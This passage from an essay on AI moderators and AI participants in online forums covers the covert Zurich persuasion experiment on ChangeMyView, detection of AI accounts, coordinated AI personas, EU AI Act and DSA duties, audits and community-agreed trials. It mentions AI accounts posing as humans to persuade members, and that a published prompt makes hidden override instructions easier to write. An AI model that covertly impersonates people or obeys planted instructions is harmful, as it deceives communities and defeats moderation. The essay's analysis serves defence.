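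Reddit did better. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. This fits the moderators' list, which shows 13 of the 34 accounts still active in late April, so Reddit had removed about 21. Lee's statement that the company knew nothing of the experiment could also be true, since Reddit could have spotted suspicious accounts without knowing who ran them. Unlike volunteer moderators, a company can see how accounts log in and whether they seem to share an operator. But more than a third of the accounts stayed active, even though the academics who ran them may not have tried very hard to hide.

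Software that judges text alone would create a lot of work for moderators. ChangeMyView's members wrote about 67,000 comments a month between 2013 and early 2018. The Zurich accounts' roughly 380 comments a month would be about one in 175 of those. A detector that caught every AI comment but wrongly flagged 1% of human comments would flag about 670 human comments a month, more than the roughly 580 that moderators removed each month for all reasons between 2015 and 2018. Volunteers would have to examine each flagged comment without a reliable way to tell whether AI wrote it, and a member who writes formally couldn't easily prove that they hadn't used AI. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* makes the related complaint that the work of keeping forums human still falls on volunteers.

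#### Accounts that work together

One operator running several AI accounts can also create a false impression of agreement. The Zurich accounts mostly didn't do this. The 1,532 released comments came from 33 accounts and were spread over 1,515 threads, so two accounts rarely appeared in the same discussion. Each account averaged under three comments a week, which is not unusual for an active member. A moderator reading any single thread would have seen no sign of coordination. Finding it would have required comparing accounts across months of discussion.

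A campaign could instead have five accounts support one another in the same thread. This would be easier to spot but could do more damage, because members take repeated agreement as evidence of what the community thinks. AI accounts could also vote. This would make bridging ratings easier to manipulate, because an operator wouldn't have to find people willing to pretend for months that they were on opposite sides.

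There is little evidence on real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of posts on social media, including in political forums. Jaidka and Ahmed cite OpenAI's 2024 account of covert campaigns that used its models to write comments and create fake personas but failed to attract much of an audience. Their failure is reassuring about those campaigns, but current models are far better, and the campaigns that investigators find are probably the clumsier ones.

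A forum could measure how well it detects AI accounts. With members' advance agreement, moderators could let a few AI accounts post for a month without inventing personal experiences, then reveal which accounts they were. They would learn how many of these accounts members and moderators reported, how many people they wrongly suspected, and how long each investigation took. The results would overstate detection, because everyone would be watching for AI accounts, but they would show whether moderators can enforce a ban on covert AI or must rely mainly on users' honesty.

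## Accountability for AI moderators and participants

When an AI moderator makes a mistake, several parties can plausibly blame one another. Suppose it removes a comment about a bus lane because it mistakes an insult the commenter was quoting for the commenter's own. While the comment stays removed, the human moderators blame the model, the company that made the model blames the moderators' prompt, and the platform says it only connected the two.

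Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain a decision, can be made to reverse it, and faces consequences if it was wrong. An AI can write an explanation and restore a comment, but it has no money or position to lose, so the consequences have to fall on people.

### Who answers for what

Each party should answer for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
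|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training and built-in instructions | Testing for errors and slant, and giving notice of changes that could alter verdicts |
| Platform | The moderation tool, the records and the accounts | Keeping logs, providing appeals and acting against covert accounts |
| Forum moderators | The rules, the prompt and which decisions are automatic | Clear wording, quick reversals and checks on the AI's work |
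| Operator of an AI participant | The account, its instructions and its aim | Disclosure, and everything the account posts |

An author whose post is removed by mistake shouldn't have to work out which party was responsible. Whoever turned on automatic removal should respond to the author first and then raise the problem with the other parties. On Reddit that would often be the forum's moderators, so the platform has to give them the records they need. They can't explain a verdict without knowing which versions of the model and prompt produced it.

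Consequences also have to suit whoever is responsible. A company can pay a fine or lose customers. An unpaid volunteer shouldn't be fined for a badly worded sentence, but could lose the right to edit the prompt. The operator of an AI participant can't face any consequences until somebody knows who they are.

### Disclosure and the EU AI Act

Disclosing the use of AI helps keep members from mistaking software for a person who has experiences and might change their mind. It also lets someone whose comment was removed know whether a person has read it yet.

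The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. It calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and whoever uses it under their own authority the deployer. Three of the duties in its Article 50 matter for written discussion:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
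- Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

All three transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The only transparency duty it postponed was the marking of output, and only for systems already on the market before August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That extension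 ended on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI, so the duty should also cover AI facilitators and participants on a forum. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. A line in the terms of use or a general notice that the site uses AI isn't enough. The duty doesn't cover spam filters or back-end tools that support a decision, because they don't interact with anyone. For the same reason, it probably doesn't cover an AI moderator that only sorts the queue, but it would cover one that answered members' complaints.

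Knowing whom an agent acts for is more useful than a label alone, but it doesn't reveal the agent's instructions. In the British chatbot experiment, the chatbot's instructions limited persuasion more than a label did.

The Act's exemptions cover much of what worries forums. Someone who uses AI privately and unpaid to write political comments does not have to label them, unless they act for an organisation that uses AI professionally. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the Zurich one might therefore be exempt from the Act's disclosure duty today, though research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

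The exemption for reviewed text is harder to use. The reviewer has to examine the substance and check the facts, and the European Commission expects the public to be able to find out who is responsible. A campaign that only screened its AI's comments for offensive language would not qualify.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also don't treat a platform as a deployer if it only carries other people's AI text, and they only encourage it to preserve the labels on that text. A forum that wants to know who is an AI therefore still needs its own rule and a way to enforce it.

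### Whether to publish the prompt

Publishing a moderation policy makes it harder for moderators to invent a rule after the event. Publishing the AI's prompt as well lets members check that its instructions match the rules they have read. For example, a civility rule can look even-handed while the prompt used to enforce it lists only the insults that one side tends to use.

Some moderators worry that a published prompt is easier to get round. Suppose moderators prompt the model to remove any accusation that another member is paid to post, unless the comment links to evidence. Publishing the prompt helps a member with a real document raise the matter properly, but it also teaches trolls to attach any link to the same accusation. Some people seem to have got round Post Guidance in a similar way. Someone who knows the exact prompt can also write a better hidden instruction to override it.

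Hiding an AI moderator's prompt protects a forum less than it seems to, because evaders can post variations from several accounts and see which ones survive. An honest member who has one post removed has to guess why. Secrecy may therefore harm ordinary members more than it hinders the people it is meant to stop.

A reasonable compromise is to publish guidance on how to interpret the rules but withhold details that help detect evasion, such as the signs that several accounts belong to one person. An outside auditor could read the withheld part. Moderators should also keep dated versions of the guidance so that an author can see which wording applied at the time.

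Even the full prompt shows only part of what determines a verdict. Neumann and colleagues argue that written instructions don't control models reliably enough to guarantee how a forum will be governed, and they recommend testing how changes to a prompt affect a model's judgements. A forum could publish such tests, for example by listing fifty borderline comments with the AI's verdict on each. Members would probably learn more from that list about what the AI treats as hostile than they would from the prompt. Moderators could repeat the test on the same comments whenever the model changes.

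The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires every online intermediary to describe its moderation tools in its terms and conditions, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. This requirement probably doesn't cover the wording of an AI system's prompt.

### Reasons, appeals and the Digital Services Act

Giving reasons guards against arbitrary decisions, because someone who knows which rule a moderator applied to their post can argue that it doesn't fit. An appeal to a person guards against an AI that is confidently wrong, or that gives a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. The Digital Services Act requires some services, but not all, to provide both.

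| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Describe rules and moderation tools in the terms | All intermediaries |
| Give authors reasons for a restriction | All hosting services, however small |
| Report yearly on moderation, including how often automated tools may err | All intermediaries except micro and small firms |
| Handle complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision | Online platforms except micro and small firms |
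| Take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms except micro and small firms |

(A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Very large platforms have all these duties whatever their staff numbers.)

The statement of reasons must give the facts and the rule, disclose any use of automation in the decision, and explain how to contest it. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that a machine is allowed to write the statement. The duty covers demoting a comment as well as removing it, but Husovec thinks a change to a ranking system that doesn't target specific items needs only a general description. If a forum demoted a comment for hostility, it would then have to give the author a reason, but it probably wouldn't have to if it ranked every comment by how well it was argued.

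Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave these to automation alone. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, Enarsson (2025) similarly concludes that EU rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. But the Act doesn't specify how closely staff must look, and someone who approves a hundred AI recommendations an hour is arguably supervising them. Husovec expects at least a proper response to the objections raised by the comment's author. It would be safer still for the reviewer to read the comment, the thread and the objection before seeing the AI's recommendation.

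The Act also has a rule that resembles the way volunteer moderators recognise bad faith. Before a platform suspends someone for frequently posting plainly illegal content, it must warn them. It must then consider what share of their posts broke the law and, where it can tell, what they intended. The rule does not cover comments that are rude but legal.

#### Outside dispute bodies

An author who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute body, which charges little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. The decision doesn't bind the platform, but a platform that loses has to pay the body's fees and the author's reasonable expenses. Husovec describes this as a system of second opinions.

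Those opinions depend on the platforms' cooperation. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, had received enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 account suspension cases. It had issued more than 7,000 default decisions in users' favour because platforms had not supplied the evidence. A default decision is better than nothing, but it doesn't establish whether the platform was right.

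A review that takes ninety days may also come too late for the discussion. The council may have painted the bus lane by then, and restoring the comment would correct the record but give no one a reason to reply. A quick review by a moderator who knows the thread is more useful to a discussion forum than a thorough one three months later.

#### Volunteer moderators

The Act fits volunteer moderation awkwardly. It defines content moderation as something done by providers, the companies that run the services, and it requires reasons when content is restricted because it is illegal or breaks the provider's own terms. On Reddit, however, volunteers do most of the moderating.

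A member can't be sure that the law entitles them to a reason from a volunteer, because its wording can support two readings. On one, the company answers for the volunteers because they act through its tools, and this reading is stronger if the company's terms tell members to obey community rules. On the other, a volunteer who applies ChangeMyView's Rule 2 is neither the provider nor enforcing the provider's terms.

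AI moderation strengthens the first reading. If a platform's own model removes a comment automatically, it is harder for the company to argue that someone else did it. A small firm that runs an independent forum is more clearly the provider. It has to give reasons but doesn't have to run a complaints system.

None of this gives members a say in the rules themselves. Husovec (2024) explains in *Content Moderation*, another chapter of the same book, that the Act limits companies' power to interpret their rules but mostly leaves companies free to write those rules. A community that wants its members to help write the rules, or the prompt, has to arrange that itself.

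### Public logs

Reasons and appeals deal with one comment at a time, so a pattern can go unnoticed. A public log lets anyone look for one across thousands of decisions. On Reddit, moderators can invite an account called publicmodlogs, which republishes their forum's moderation log. The communities that Alipour and colleagues studied had all done so, but only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in their logs came with a usable reason.

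An AI moderator's log could easily be more complete than a human moderator's, because software can record the rule applied, the model and prompt versions, and any reversal for every decision. The log should leave out removed text when publishing it would spread a threat or somebody's home address. Auditors could read those comments privately.

The EU keeps a far larger public record, a database of platforms' statements of reasons. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms. Such a record can show how much platforms automate but not which removals were wrong.

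The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many removals were wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Platforms overturned about four in ten of the decisions that people challenged in the second half of 2025, according to the platforms' own figures, which Maynard compiled in a personal blog post, *DSA appeals do they work*. The platforms also imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, nearly all of them on YouTube, and these suspensions could discourage some people with good cases too.

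### An audit of two political sides

An audit can find errors that nobody reports and show who is harmed by them, which averages can hide. Suppose supporters and opponents of a carbon tax each post 5,000 comments on a forum, and 500 on each side break the rules. An AI moderator removes 90% of the violations on both sides, but also some comments that follow the rules.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
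|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Proper comments wrongly removed | 90 of 4,500 (2%) | 270 of 4,500 (6%) |
| Total removed | 540 | 720 |

The AI makes 460 mistakes in 10,000 comments, 360 of them wrongful removals and 100 missed violations. Its 95.4% accuracy would look respectable in a yearly report, but opponents lose three times as many proper comments as supporters. An AI that wrongly removed 180 comments from each side would have the same accuracy.

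Suppose that one wronged author in ten appeals, and that the moderators judge every appeal correctly. They restore 36 comments, 9 from supporters and 27 from opponents, and never learn about the other 324. They might notice the imbalance. But if opponents have lost faith in the forum and only one in thirty of the wronged opponents appeals, the moderators restore 9 comments from each side and conclude that the AI is fair.

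A random sample doesn't depend on who complains. Auditors could draw 100 removed comments from each side, mix them with comments that stayed up, and ask people from both sides to judge them without knowing which ones the AI removed. On average, they would find about 17 wrongful removals among the supporters' comments and 38 among the opponents', a difference too large to attribute to chance. Applying those rates to all 540 and 720 removals gives roughly the true totals of 90 and 270 wrongful removals.

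The auditors have to draw their sample from the removed comments. If they drew 100 comments from everything each side had posted, they would find only about two wrongful removals on one side and five on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They should also check comments that stayed up, since an AI can favour a side by overlooking that side's violations. Only about one in 90 of those comments breaks a rule here, so that check needs a much larger sample.

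In a real audit, reviewers would disagree about some comments, as moderators do, so at least two people from each side should judge each comment, and the auditors should publish how often the reviewers disagree. The auditors also have to decide which side a comment is on. They can usually tell from the comment and the thread, without profiling the author's politics.

### Switching the AI off

Audits and appeals take days or weeks, while a faulty update could remove thousands of comments in an evening. Moderators should therefore be able to turn off automatic removal in their own forum immediately, without asking the company, and the company should be able to turn it off everywhere.

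The switch only prevents new mistakes, so moderators also need a way to recover what the AI has removed since a given date. Husovec reads the Digital Services Act as requiring platforms to keep removed content until the time for an internal appeal has passed. In the carbon tax example, restoring everything at once would bring back 900 violations along with 360 proper comments. The moderators would do better to review the removals in a queue, starting with the side and the rule that the audit found most affected.

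A forum can use the off switch only if it can manage without the AI. A team that has shrunk because software did most of the moderating may keep a harmful system running, since the alternative is no moderation. Turning the AI off for a day every few months would show whether the team could cope.

### A trial the community has agreed to

Asking for a community's consent guards against experiments on its members that they would have refused, like the one outsiders ran on ChangeMyView. It also involves people who know the forum well enough to spot a bad design.

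The r/science experiment, in which pinned rules improved newcomers' compliance, is a good model. Matias developed it with the moderators, who invited him to collect the data with his software, CivilServant. The moderators and MIT's ethics board reviewed the study. Matias wrote the analysis plan in advance, left some threads without the pinned rules for comparison, and reported back to the community. He built CivilServant so that other communities could run their own experiments.

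An AI that deletes comments or joins an argument can do more damage in a month than a pinned message can, so the moderators' agreement alone isn't enough. For an AI moderator, a trial might go like this:

1. The moderators publish a proposal that names the model, the prompt, the people responsible and anyone paying for the work. Members discuss it and vote. The moderators check for support on each political side, because a majority could otherwise approve an AI whose mistakes fall mostly on other people.
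2. Members and researchers agree on the outcomes before the trial starts. The main one might be the share of proper comments that each side loses. Others could be missed violations, replies between opponents and the number of members who leave.
3. Software assigns threads at random. The AI judges the comments in all of them but acts in only half, while the moderators handle the rest as usual.
4. Reviewers from both sides judge a random sample of comments from both halves, without knowing who decided what.
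5. Someone outside the research team watches the results and stops the trial if they cross an agreed limit, for example if either side is losing more than 5% of its proper comments.
6. The researchers publish the results, whatever they are, and members vote on whether to keep the AI.

The control threads matter because human moderators make mistakes too. If volunteers remove 4% of one side's acceptable comments and 8% of the other's, an AI that removes 2% and 6% is an improvement for both sides, even though the gap between them is the same. Without the control threads, the forum might reject the AI for a bias its volunteers already had.

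The stopping rule should apply only to harm. If researchers also stop as soon as the AI looks beneficial, they are likely to stop after an unusually good week and overstate the gain. The limit should also allow for chance, since a weekly sample of twenty comments could cross it by accident.

Members would know about the trial, and anyone whose post was removed would learn from the notice that an AI had removed it. Some people would behave differently as a result, and some who distrust AI might leave, so the trial should include departures among its outcomes. But for a forum deciding whether to adopt an AI moderator, disclosure makes the trial more realistic, because members would also know about the AI in normal use.
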